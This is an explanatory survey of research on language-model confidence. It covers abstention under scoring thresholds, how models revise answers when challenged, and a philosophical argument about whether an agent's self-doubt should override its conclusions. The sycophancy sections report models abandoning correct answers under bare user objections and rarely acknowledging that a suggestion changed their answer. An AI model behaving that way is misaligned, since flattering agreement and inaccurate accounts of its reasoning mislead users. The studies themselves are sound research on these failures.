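Without the request for a confidence score, the model abstained on 75% of the questions and was worse at choosing which ones. Tests with extreme payoffs also showed that it followed the numbers only loosely. In a version without the principles, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for an error from 1 to 100, which lifts the rational threshold from 70% to over 99%, but the share of would-be errors withheld only went from 48% to 47%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 increased that share to 78%.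 A right answer still earned only 1 point, so abstaining was always the better choice, yet GPT-5 mini still gave 68% of its would-be right answers. The payoffs seem to work more as a hint about how welcome abstention is than as terms in a calculation.

### What following a threshold requires

Moon breaks compliance into requirements that an experimenter can test separately: abstention must be available as a reply, the model must compare the threshold with a probability of being correct, and it must have a usable estimate of that probability. A prompt that only names the abstention reply can raise the abstention rate without affecting the comparison or the estimate.

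The 12 models in Moon's main experiment are the versions of OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B that their developers released after successive stages of training. They answered short trivia questions in their own words. At a threshold of 0.75, wording had large effects:

| Prompt | Average abstention rate |
|---|---|
| Scoring rule and "Keep your reply to a few words" | 9% |
| Scoring rule as Kalai and colleagues phrase it | 20% |
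| Scoring rule as point penalties | 24% |
| Permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold | 55% |
| Scoring rule and a line allowing only an answer or "I abstain" | 91% |

The "I abstain" line raised abstention from 4% to 54% even when the prompt contained no scoring rule. With both the line and the rule, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, but abstention was already 93% at 0.5 and had little room to rise. Without the line, the same increase in the threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 points, even though it had plenty of room to rise.

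Individual decisions were often inconsistent too. If a model's estimate of its chances is fixed and it declines a question at one threshold, it should also decline at any higher threshold. Without the "I abstain" line, models violated this rule on 13.5% of questions on average, and the final version of OLMo 3 did so on 40%. Moon's design can't rule out the possibility that stating a threshold changes the model's estimate.

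With the line, reversals were rare, and the flat abstention rate could reflect low confidence, since a model that puts nearly every answer below 50% should decline nearly everything at all three thresholds. Such low confidence would be too pessimistic for these models, though. A recalibrated version of P(True), the model's own judgment of its finished answer, selected 46% of the questions at a threshold of 0.5, and the models answered 71% of those correctly.

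### Giving the model the probability

Moon tested the comparison separately by supplying the estimate. The prompt contained a question, the model's own answer, a sentence such as "The probability that the candidate answer is correct is 70%", and the scoring rule. The model then had to choose whether to give the answer or abstain. At 70%, it should give the answer when the threshold is 0.5 and abstain when the threshold is 0.9. The 12 models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

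The scale is strict, since a model with its thresholds in the right places but a gradual response could score only 0.22. But the models' thresholds were also in the wrong places. When the stated threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the supplied probability at which the final OLMo 3 was equally likely to answer or abstain rose only from 0.55 to 0.68. For the final Tulu 3, it fell from 0.11 to 0.05. The responses of Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 also depended about as much on the model's own judgment of the answer as on the supplied probability, so the test doesn't fully isolate the comparison for those two models.

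The average score rose to 0.18 when the prompt described an unspecified quiz question instead of showing a real one. This suggests some ability to compare two numbers, which a concrete answer interferes with. Among other open models Moon tested, Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31 with real questions. But when they had to estimate their own chances of being correct, with the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points.

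### Why the results differ

| Study | Models | Form of reply | Effect of raising the stated bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues | GPT-4o and three open models with 27 to 671 billion parameters | One of four options, or "5" | More abstention, but at the wrong thresholds |
| Kalai and colleagues | Four frontier models | Free text | More abstention, but too many errors |
| Zong and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | Free text | No increase with a larger penalty, more abstention with a larger reward |
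| Moon | 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters | Free text | No increase |

Model size may explain part of the gap, but Moon also tested two models with 32 billion parameters, more than Gemma 3 27B has, and raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed their abstention by less than 1 point with the "I abstain" line. The wider range of thresholds that Kumaran and colleagues used, from 0% to 100%, doesn't explain the gap. Their fitted rule for GPT-4o implies that, at 80% confidence, raising the threshold only from 50% to 90% would still raise abstention from about 53% to 80%.

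The form of the question probably matters more. The multiple-choice prompt lists abstention as a numbered option alongside the answers, and in the fourth phase the models were told to rate their confidence before comparing it with the threshold. Under Moon's rule, the model has to work out those steps itself. Gemma's failure under the original wording also suggests that the form of the question matters. Running the multiple-choice prompt on Moon's small models would show how much of the difference comes from the prompt.

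The two experiments also measured different things. A regression can show that a model abstains more often when it is less confident, as GPT-4o does. Compliance means answering exactly when confidence exceeds the stated threshold, and GPT-4o falls far short of that. Large models can therefore act on their confidence without following the threshold they were given.

### What a high abstention rate proves

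At a threshold of 0.75, the final version of OLMo 3 abstained on 88% of 200 questions from a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA. It answered the other 24 and got them all wrong. It scored −0.36, close to GPT-5's −0.31 on the full test, although the question sets and graders differed. Abstaining so often spared OLMo 3 many penalties, but didn't show that the model could tell which answers to keep.

Zong and colleagues found an even clearer case in Llama-3-8B. When told to say "I don't know" if uncertain, it answered only 0.2% of the questions, with a *J* of 0.006. This shows that a prompt can make a model abstain. To show that the model uses its confidence, researchers have to examine which answers it withholds, which is why the forced guesses matter. They can test whether it follows a threshold by changing the threshold and checking that abstention rises without reversals.

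The measured abstention rate depends on how abstentions are counted. Among replies from OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 that lacked the "I abstain" line, a language model grader judged some to be abstentions from their content, while a program that searched the first sentence for phrases such as "I don't know" found almost none. The counting method also affected Moon's comparison of the models' decisions with P(True). On average, the models discarded about 7 more right answers per 100 abstentions than P(True) would have, but the size and even the direction of the gap varied between models.

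### Moving the threshold outside, or training it in

Moon also had a program decide which of the models' answers to release. It collected an answer to every question and released only those whose recalibrated P(True) exceeded the threshold, so coverage couldn't rise with the threshold. The program released answers to 46% of the questions at 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9, while models given the "I abstain" line answered 7 to 9% at every threshold. The program scored 0.13 points per question higher than those models at 0.5, but had no clear advantage at 0.75.

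That result depended on calibrating the program with the same kinds of questions as the test. When Moon calibrated it on common trivia and applied it to PopQA, it answered 29% of the questions at 0.75 and scored worse than if it had abstained on every question. An external threshold controls how often a system answers only in that a stricter setting never produces more answers. Whether those answers are good enough depends on the calibration data.

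Training gave mixed results. Moon fine-tuned the final OLMo 3 on 2,276 trivia questions, with an answer as the target if recalibrated P(True) exceeded the stated threshold and "I don't know" as the target otherwise. One version saw thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 in training, and another saw 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The table gives the share of test questions each then answered:

| Stated threshold | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
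|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on two thresholds | 17% | 31% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| Trained on four thresholds | 64% | 27% | 19% | 5% | 0% |
| External program | 68% | 36% | 27% | 10% | 1% |

The version trained on two thresholds answered fewer questions at 0.3 than at 0.5, when it should have answered more. Training on four thresholds fixed this and cut reversals from 14.6% of questions to 0.1%, although Moon used 50% more examples for that version and trained it only once. It still failed a test specified in advance, mainly because its decisions at new thresholds didn't match the external program's closely enough.

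Both versions had learned behavior that depended on the wording of the prompt. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" at a threshold of 0.75 made them answer about 93% of the questions. Training OLMo 3 to state better confidence scores also failed, and in two of three runs the model stated 29% confidence for almost every answer.

The same methods worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, in a single run with 500 questions. At the unseen threshold of 0.75, training raised its score from −0.05 to 0.09. Qwen also chose better when trained on labels from its own right and wrong answers than on labels from OLMo's. The source of the labels made no detectable difference for OLMo, which suggests it had learned which questions are generally hard rather than which ones it would get wrong.

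## What do models do when evidence turns against their answer?

After a model answers, a user may object, a search may return a page that conflicts with the answer, or the model's own reasoning may contain a mistake. The model should revise its answer as much as the new information warrants, which is sometimes not at all. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, models revised too much in some of these situations and too little in others.

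### An adviser who disagrees

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, studied how models respond to contrary advice. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak, and calculated its confidence from its token probabilities. A second prompt repeated the question and added advice supposedly from another language model, with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%. The researchers had invented this adviser, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer.

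The researchers could also hide Gemma's first answer by replacing it with "xx". A person would remember having answered, but Gemma's only record of its answer was the text in its input, so they could measure its confidence in an answer and then test it as though it had never given one.

Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the adviser gave no answer, and so no new evidence, Gemma never changed a visible answer, and its confidence was 21 percentage points too high. This is a *choice-supportive bias*, a tendency to favour an option because one has already chosen it. In a control experiment, Gemma had to pick the even number from a pair, and the researchers sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. It changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time and its own answer 8.8% of the time, so it wasn't simply copying its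 earlier text.

Opposing advice had too strong an effect in the other direction. With its answer hidden, Gemma lost 2.58 times as much confidence as Bayes's rule requires when the adviser disagreed. It gained only about 1.1 times the correct amount when the adviser agreed. On a question with two options, a Bayesian should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the Bayesian's own confidence. Gemma switched far more readily:

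| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence below which a Bayesian switches | Confidence below which Gemma usually switched |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

For example, someone who is 90% sure of an answer should still be 79% sure after an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. Gemma usually gave up its answer in such cases. An adviser with 50% accuracy is only guessing, so its advice should have no effect.

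These two biases explain how the same model can seem both stubborn and easily swayed. In an ordinary conversation the model's answer stays visible, which makes it overconfident until someone objects. An objection then lowers its confidence too far, and whether it changes its answer depends on which bias is stronger. Gemma switched after 39.2% of opposing advice when its answer was visible and 85.0% when it was hidden. Its average confidence after opposing advice was 9 points too high with the answer visible and 30 points too low with it hidden. The error was smaller with the answer visible because the two biases partly cancelled out, so the smaller error doesn't show that Gemma weighed the advice well.

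The larger Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their first answers more often when they could see them than when the answers were hidden. Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o, the two models whose token probabilities the researchers could read, also overreacted to opposing advice. If a user asks the question again in a new chat and mentions the objection there, the model's bias toward its first answer should disappear, but it will probably still overreact to the objection.

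### Passages that support, conflict or have nothing to do with the question

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o written passages instead of advice. The passage supported the right answer, conflicted with it, or belonged to a different question. In another version, the researchers added negated copies of some sentences to the supporting passage, so that it partly contradicted itself. The models then answered and stated their confidence. The table shows the results on SciQ, a set of science questions:

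| Passage | GPT-3.5 confidence | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-4o confidence | GPT-4o accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 67.0% | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| Supporting | 94.3% | 84.1% | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| Supporting, partly contradicted | 94.5% | 84.7% | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| Conflicting | 82.7% | 57.2% | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Irrelevant | 71.4% | 53.0% | 86.1% | 70.0% |

Both models used good evidence well, and sentences contradicting it made almost no difference. Conflicting passages led GPT-3.5 to pick up false information, lowering its accuracy by about 10 points but its confidence by only 2. Across the study, only GPT-4o's stated confidence fell clearly in response to such passages.

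Irrelevant passages lowered confidence more than conflicting ones did, although they should have had no effect. GPT-3.5's confidence and accuracy both fell by about 14 points, so its lower confidence was partly justified. The more basic problem was that an unrelated passage affected its answers at all. On school maths problems, though, irrelevant text slightly raised GPT-3.5's confidence. Both models are now old, so these results are better evidence of how models can go wrong than of how often current ones do.

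### Disagreement without a reason

A user who replies "I don't think that's right" provides a little evidence against the answer, since people presumably object to wrong answers more often than to right ones. If they object three times as often, an objection divides the odds that the answer is right by three, so confidence of 0.6 falls to 0.33 and confidence of 0.9 falls to 0.75. A model that treated the objection as evidence would give up many answers it was unsure of and keep most of the others.

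Researchers ran nearly this test in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026). After a model answered correctly, they replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Models that had only been pretrained gave up at most 20% of their right answers at nearly every level of certainty. The released versions, which had been trained further, gave up more than half of the right answers they were least sure of and between 6% and 52% of those they were most sure of. This tendency to give up right answers was already present after the first stage of further training, in which a model learns from example responses.

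The models were also told, "I think the answer is X." OLMo 2 and the chat versions of Mistral and Llama 3.1 abandoned their answers at about the same rate whether their confidence was high or low, which the paper classifies as compliance instead of updating on evidence. The chat version of Qwen2.5 behaved more like a Bayesian, abandoning nearly all of its least confident answers and about a quarter of its most confident ones.

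More capable models also change their answers when challenged. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11% of answers, and asserting a false alternative changed 15 to 34%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 18% of trials.

A bare objection is a reason to be less sure, but it doesn't support any particular alternative, so a model that gives up its answer should usually leave the question open. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) measured how often models did this, and how often they switched to a wrong answer, under several kinds of pushback. The Llama model dropped a right answer without replacing it in 8.2% of cases and switched to a wrong answer in about 43%. For the Qwen model, the figures were 1.4% and 42%. The paper also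 found that searching responses for the right answer misses many switches, because "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" still contains "Mars". Using a language model as the grader raised the measured rates by about 18 and 24 points.

#### Flattery or misplaced trust?

This kind of giving in is called *sycophancy*, which researchers often attribute to training on human ratings that reward agreement. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that the desire for approval explains less than it seems to. They took multiple-choice questions that two GPT-5.6 models and two Claude 5 models answered correctly, and added a claim that a particular wrong option was right. The models adopted the claim more often when it came from a source that seemed credible, such as an expert or a lookup tool, than when it came from the user, and more often as the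 source's stated accuracy rose. When the user and a trustworthy source supported different wrong options, models that changed their answer usually followed the source. Telling a model that only an independent grader would see its answer made little difference.

The user still had some special influence, because models followed an unsupported claim from the user more often than the same claim from a neutral third party. But most of the pattern looks like ordinary updating that gives the user's word too much weight. This makes sycophancy hard to remove without also making models ignore good evidence. Shapira and colleagues compared how often models accepted suggestions on a set of questions where half of the suggestions were correct:

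| Model | Accepts the user's suggestion | Accepts a suggestion from a source described as trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 would do better on a test that measured only sycophancy, but it also rejected nearly three-quarters of the suggestions from trustworthy sources. System prompts that warned models against sycophancy lowered both rates. In two small open models, the researchers zeroed 1,000 weights chosen only for their role in giving in to users. The models then gave in less, but they also accepted fewer valid corrections from reliable sources. Their performance on general tests stayed about the same.

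Agreement among other models can have a similar effect. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, showed four small open models the answers of six invented peers, without any supporting reasons. The models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers when the peers were split, and 62.9% when all six agreed on a wrong answer. Six correct peers had a smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that the models corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%.

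This comparison exaggerates how much easier models are to mislead than to correct. In the split group, three peers already supported the right answer, while the other three each chose a different wrong one. Switching to six wrong answers therefore changed the evidence more than switching to six right ones. Qu and colleagues also note that questions a model initially gets wrong are probably harder.

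When its peers were unanimous, Qwen2.5 7B abandoned 95.5% of its right answers and fixed 98.2% of its wrong ones, while Gemma 2 9B abandoned 18.4% and fixed 5.0%. Neither model was good at telling when its peers were right, because Qwen followed almost any consensus and Gemma resisted almost any. Asking the models to reflect before giving a final answer made them less willing to change their answers, right or wrong.

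Users can't rely on a model to report when their suggestion changed its answer. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) found that nine of 11 frontier models acknowledged this in only 1 to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini did so in 71% of cases, but it also credited the suggestion in 65% of cases where the suggestion had made no difference.

### Mistakes in the model's own text

Models often accept mistakes in their own text that they would correct in someone else's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply. For example, one prompt had the user claim that 1 + 1 is 3, while another had the model begin its own reply with that claim and continue from there. Tsui defines the *self-correction blind spot* as

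blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after the model's error) / (accuracy after the user's error).

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in how often it reaches the right answer when the error is its own rather than the user's. If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after the user's error and 20% of the time after its own, its blind spot is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 75%. The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%.

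The models knew enough to correct the error, since they could fix the same one in a user's message. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Tsui attributes the problem to training data. In five ordinary sets of training examples, the median example contained no words that signal a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". In two sets written by reasoning models, the median example contained 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two sets reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models already had little or no blind spot.

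The 64.5% figure applies to errors that Tsui inserted, and doesn't measure the share of real mistakes that models could correct but don't. When Tsui showed models their own errors as if someone else had made them, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8%. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest.

*The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) replicated the effect with nine models but interpreted it differently. The researchers inserted a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In other versions, they also presented the same step as a user message, a tool's output or an entry in the system's memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject, at least one of these changes made the model significantly more likely to point out and reject the error, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Repeating the step within the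 model's own reasoning barely helped, so drawing attention to the error wasn't enough.

However, presenting the error as external didn't clearly improve the final answers. Models often recalculated the right result without mentioning the false step, which counted as a failure to correct the error under the strict scoring. Part of the apparent blind spot may therefore be a failure to report errors rather than to fix them. Each combination included only 30 problems, which Chen and colleagues chose because the model didn't point out the error without being asked to check.

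Models don't always make these silent repairs. In a separate test on arithmetic problems that Qwen2.5 72B could solve, it adopted a false step from its own reasoning about 83% of the time, but adopted the same step from an outside source at most 3.3% of the time. One likely reason it resisted outside errors here, unlike in the sycophancy results, is that a model can recalculate 5 × 16 but often can't check a fact it has recalled. Telling the model to treat its memory as true and not verify it weakened this resistance, raising the adoption rate for false steps placed there from 3.3% to 70%.

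Models that use search tools also tend to repeat their mistakes. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), models that received no new evidence repeated their earlier wrong answer in 84 to 95% of the cases where they committed to an answer.

*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) suggests why models leave some of their mistakes unchallenged. Steering a model towards believing its answer made it more likely to stop writing right after it. Steering it away from that belief made it add details, such as a person's birthplace and profession, which gave it more chances to notice a conflict. "Wait" may help partly because it also keeps the model writing.

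### When the grounds fail

In most of these experiments, the new information supports a different answer or only expresses doubt, rather than undercutting the grounds for the first answer. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) includes undercutting in a test of 1,440 problems about formal arguments, which can rebut, undercut or *undermine* one another. An undermining attack denies a premise, for example by showing that the web page behind the answer "3 July" gives 3 June. A program works out which claims survive, including any reinstated after their attackers are defeated, and uses the results to grade the models.

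Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did best of the 18 models, solving 82.4% of the problems completely. It solved only 57.5% completely when diagnosing defeat, a task in which the model must identify where the support for a rejected claim fails and which attacks are responsible. Its partial-credit score on that task was 93.6 out of 100, so even its incomplete diagnoses were mostly right. Qwen3.5 27B showed a similar gap when deciding which claims survive, scoring 88.7 with partial credit but solving only 35.8% of the problems completely. Small errors can matter because a wrongly accepted claim may be the basis for others.

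The main results group scores by task, so they don't show whether models find undercutting harder than rebutting. Nearly all the problems are written in symbols, which makes them a better test of whether models can trace defeat than of whether they notice it in ordinary text.

Training on the problems helped much more with building arguments than with analysing them. On new problems, Qwen3.5 4B improved from 24.4% to 80.0% on tasks such as defending a claim under attack, but only from 16.4% to 26.6% on analysis. Deveci and colleagues also tested it on Belief-R, a benchmark in ordinary language that checks whether models withdraw earlier conclusions when new information requires it. The model almost never did, before or after training.

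#### Retracted papers and unreliable sources

Retractions provide a more realistic test. When a journal retracts a paper because its data are unreliable, the paper no longer supports its finding, but the finding may still be true. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed papers that journals had retracted before October 2023. The models had no web access, but their training data extended well beyond that date. They described 82 to 88% of the papers as not retracted. When they recognised a retraction, they often gave the wrong reason for it.

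Many responses said that nothing in the title or abstract indicated a retraction, which suggests that the models were checking the text they were given instead of recalling what they had learned. When given the full text of three other papers with "RETRACTED:" in their titles, the models did much better, recognising the retraction in eight of nine responses. They also rarely claimed that a valid paper had been retracted, so almost all their errors were missed retractions.

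Thelwall's test measures whether models can identify retracted papers, but a model that can might still repeat those papers' findings. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example in which OLMo 3 7B confidently repeated a scientific claim that later corrections had invalidated.

Models can also give too much weight to a source when the input shows that the source is unreliable. Gemma often followed the adviser that was right 50% of the time, even though the prompt described that accuracy as no better than chance. In another of Kim and colleagues' tests, passages gave the right answer but based it on a guess or a vague memory. The models' accuracy rose because the passages contained the answer. Their stated confidence stayed close to its level without a passage, which suggests that they partly discounted the poor grounds. But confidence measured from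 token probabilities or repeated samples rose somewhat, as it did with good evidence.

### Too much revision or too little?

Models respond best to explicit rebutting evidence from a source whose reliability they know. They usually revise in the right direction, and revise more when the source is more reliable, but the size of the revision can be wrong. Gemma overreacted to opposing advice, while Claude Opus 5 seems to have underreacted to trustworthy sources. Models respond worst to defeaters they have to find for themselves, such as a false step in their own reasoning or a retraction somewhere in their training data, and their usual error in these cases is to revise too little.

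When models face disagreement alone, their usual error is to revise too much, often by switching to another answer that the objection didn't support. Experiments haven't yet established whether models generally revise too much or too little in response to undercutting evidence. They tend to miss retractions and so revise too little, but they can also follow a source that they should ignore. Making a model revise less readily would reduce some of these errors and worsen others, so a test of revision should include both objections that deserve a change of answer and objections that don't.

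## When should a model's doubt about its reasoning overrule its conclusion?

In an example from Agolli, a software agent examines a widely used code library and concludes, through sound reasoning, that one of its functions lets an attacker run commands the function should block. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, without identifying a particular mistake. The warning is wrong this time, but the agent has no way to tell. When the agent assesses its own work, it accepts the warning and judges its conclusion unjustified.

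When an agent doubts the reasoning behind a conclusion, the natural rule is to drop the conclusion. Developers could build this in as a *veto*, which withdraws every conclusion that the agent's self-assessment rejects. An agent that keeps such a conclusion is in a state of *epistemic akrasia*, which means believing something while also believing that one isn't justified in believing it. Many philosophers think akrasia is irrational. But even if they are right, that doesn't by itself support the veto, because the agent could also end the conflict by giving up its doubt.

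### What a misleading warning does to a belief

On the *defeat view*, the warning removes the justification for the conclusion even if the original reasoning was sound. *Higher-Order Evidence* (Christensen 2010) describes a medical resident who, after diagnosing a patient, learns from a nurse that he has been awake for 36 hours. He should become less confident in the diagnosis until he has rechecked his thinking. Christensen argues that even a perfect reasoner should lose confidence if she receives strong but misleading evidence that someone has given her a drug that impairs logic, because her perfection wouldn't make it rational to ignore that evidence.

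*Evidence as a guide to truth* (Horowitz 2014) also rejects akrasia, arguing that it licenses bad reasoning and irrational action. Its best-known argument concerns *bootstrapping*. Suppose Aisha, the pilot at risk of hypoxia, does ten fuel calculations and believes each result despite her doubts. She can then check her answers against what she believes, count ten successes out of ten, and conclude that the altitude never affected her. This is absurd, because she has checked her answers only against themselves. A model that graded its past answers against its own judgment could build up the same worthless record.

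The defeat view doesn't easily explain what happens to the original evidence. If Aisha's gauges and maps logically entail that she has enough fuel, they still do after she checks her altitude. She then seems required both to believe what her evidence entails and to suspend judgment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christensen accepts that this is a real dilemma, in which lowering her confidence is the best response but still violates a requirement of rationality. He also argues in *Epistemic Akrasia* (2022) that akratic beliefs are sometimes rational, so his view doesn't rest on a general ban on akrasia.

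Titelbaum, in *Rationality's Fixed Point*, starts from the claim that akrasia is irrational and reaches the opposite conclusion about which attitude should yield. Suppose the evidence requires someone to believe *p*, but she could also rationally believe that it forbids believing *p*. She could then be rationally akratic, which the starting claim rules out. So a false belief about what rationality requires must itself be irrational. Titelbaum limits this thesis to truths that a person could know without observation. The thesis implies that when two equally informed people disagree, the one who judged the evidence correctly should keep their view.

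The obvious objection is that a pilot who really is impaired will also think she judged the evidence correctly. Titelbaum can reply that the thesis is a standard for evaluating states of mind, not advice. Such a standard is of little use to someone designing an agent, who needs a rule the agent can follow. In *It's OK to Make Mistakes*, Field (2017) rejects the thesis and holds that people can be rationally mistaken about what rationality requires.

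*Level-splitters*, including Maria Lasonen-Aarnio and Brian Weatherson, think that Aisha's belief about the fuel should follow her gauges and maps, and her belief about her own reasoning should follow the evidence about hypoxia. On this view, she may rationally believe both that she has enough fuel and that her evidence probably doesn't support this. The difficulty for this view is explaining why she may not go on to bootstrap.

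Akrasia seems harmless in some cases. *The rationality of epistemic akrasia* (Hawthorne, Isaacs and Lasonen-Aarnio, 2021) presents several families of counterexamples to the ban on akrasia. In a much-discussed case due to Timothy Williamson, Chloe glances at a clock with a minute hand but no markings. Suppose the rational response is to put 50% confidence in the minute the hand really points to and 25% in each neighbouring minute. If the hand points to 20, Chloe should be 50% confident in 20. But she also thinks it may point to 19 or 21, and in either case the rational confidence in 20 would be only 25%. Averaged over the possibilities she takes seriously, the rational confidence in 20 is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 25% = 37.5%. She is more confident in 20 than she expects it is rational to be, even though she has responded to the clock exactly as she should.

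### Deferring as a policy

The strongest defence of the veto comes from a level-splitter and doesn't depend on settling this dispute. In *Dispositional Evaluations and Defeat*, Lasonen-Aarnio imagines Lobelia working through real forensic cases in a mountain hut to pass the time. Lobelia correctly works out that Penelope committed a crime. A friend, an expert in expedition medicine, then tells her that she has hypoxia and that her reasoning is probably flawed. The friend is wrong, since people don't normally develop hypoxia at that altitude. Lobelia keeps her belief, and Lasonen-Aarnio thinks Lobelia may still know that Penelope did it.

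Lobelia is still open to criticism for the disposition behind her belief. Ideally, she would ignore misleading warnings and heed accurate ones, but that would require her to detect errors she had already missed. Climbers face the same problem with harnesses and knots. Double-checking only after a mistake would save time, but a climber who could tell when she had made one would not need the check, so climbers learn to check every time. Similarly, Lobelia can realistically either keep her belief after every such warning or suspend judgment after every one.

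The better policy depends on how often the warnings are right. Suppose a true belief scores 1, a false one −L and suspending judgment 0, and suppose flawed reasoning always leads to a false belief. If 90% of the warnings are right, keeping the belief scores 0.1 − 0.9L on average, which is negative unless false beliefs do almost no harm. If only 10% are right, it scores 0.9 − 0.1L, which is positive until L reaches 9. Lasonen-Aarnio welcomes this result because there is always some chance that one's reasoning was flawed, and someone who suspended judgment at every hint of a flaw would never stop.

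### An agent that can partly tell

Agolli replies that an artificial agent may have an option that Lobelia lacks. An internal signal might indicate whether the agent's reasoning was sound and affect which conclusions it keeps when challenged, even though the part of the agent that judges its reasoning can't access that signal. Agolli calls such an agent *dissociated*. An imperfect signal can still produce better results than always deferring.

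Suppose the agent reaches 1,000 conclusions and is warned that the reasoning behind each is unsound. Nine in ten warnings are right, so 900 conclusions come from unsound reasoning and 100 from sound reasoning. Keeping a sound conclusion scores 1, keeping an unsound one scores −1, and dropping either scores 0. The signal is present for 95 of the sound conclusions and 45 of the unsound ones.

| Policy | Sound conclusions kept | Unsound conclusions kept | Score |
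|---|---|---|---|
| Drop everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep everything | 100 | 900 | −800 |
| Keep a conclusion if the signal is present | 95 | 45 | +50 |

Without the signal, the agent should defer to every warning, as Lasonen-Aarnio's argument implies. With it, deferring throws away 50 points.

The self-assessment may also have information of its own, such as the result of a fallible check on the disputed step. Agolli supposes that it approves a conclusion when this check is favourable and rejects it otherwise:

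| Signal | Check | Sound | Unsound | Agent's decision | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Favourable | 38 | 1 | Keep | Approve |
| Present | Unfavourable | 57 | 44 | Keep | Reject |
| Absent | Favourable | 2 | 19 | Drop | Approve |
| Absent | Unfavourable | 3 | 836 | Drop | Reject |

The self-assessment is right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions: it approves 40 sound ones and rejects 880 unsound ones. Yet giving it a veto lowers the score from 50 to 37. The veto changes the outcome only when the agent would keep a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects. This happens in 101 cases, and the self-assessment is wrong in 57 of them. These cases are unusual because the agent keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present, and the signal is usually present because the reasoning was sound.

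Being right 920 times is also only a small improvement over rejecting every conclusion without examining it, which would be right 900 times. When nine out of ten cases have the same answer, overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a self-assessment tells correct conclusions from incorrect ones.

### How much depends on the numbers

Agolli presents the example as a possibility and acknowledges that it relies on equal weights for good and bad conclusions. If keeping an unsound conclusion loses 3 points instead of 1, following the signal scores 95 − 3 × 45 = −40, which is worse than dropping everything. Adding the veto raises the score to 38 − 3 × 1 = 35. In general, the veto helps when the penalty for keeping an unsound conclusion is more than 57/44, or about 1.3 points. This is the threshold rule for answering, applied to the disputed conclusions. Of these, 56% are sound, so the agent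 should keep them only if its threshold is below 56%.

The signal in the example is also very good, with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.85 for the probe that Orgad and colleagues used to detect one model's wrong answers to trivia questions. Suppose a signal with an AUROC of 0.85 were present for 85% of the sound conclusions and 15% of the unsound ones. The agent would keep 85 sound and 135 unsound conclusions and score −50. With equal weights and warnings that are right 90% of the time, the signal must be more than nine times as likely to accompany sound reasoning as unsound for the agent to score above zero. An agent with a graded signal could meet this requirement by keeping only the conclusions with the highest signal values, but it would keep fewer sound ones.

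So ignoring a credible warning is justified only when the signal is strong and mistakes do fairly little harm. A security agent about to publish a report might meet neither condition. But the example shows that developers can't justify a veto just by pointing out that the self-assessment is usually right.

### Why agreement is a poor target

Instead of imposing a veto, developers could reward an agent whenever its conclusions and self-assessments agree, but an agent can reach agreement by changing either one. In Agolli's contrasting case, an auditing agent concludes that a company paid an invoice twice because two ledger entries share an identifier. Identifiers in this ledger aren't unique, so the agent's self-assessment correctly rejects the conclusion, but the agent keeps it anyway. Like the agent that examined the code library, the auditing agent has a conclusion that conflicts with its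 self-assessment. The auditing agent should drop its conclusion, whereas the other agent needs a better-informed self-assessment.

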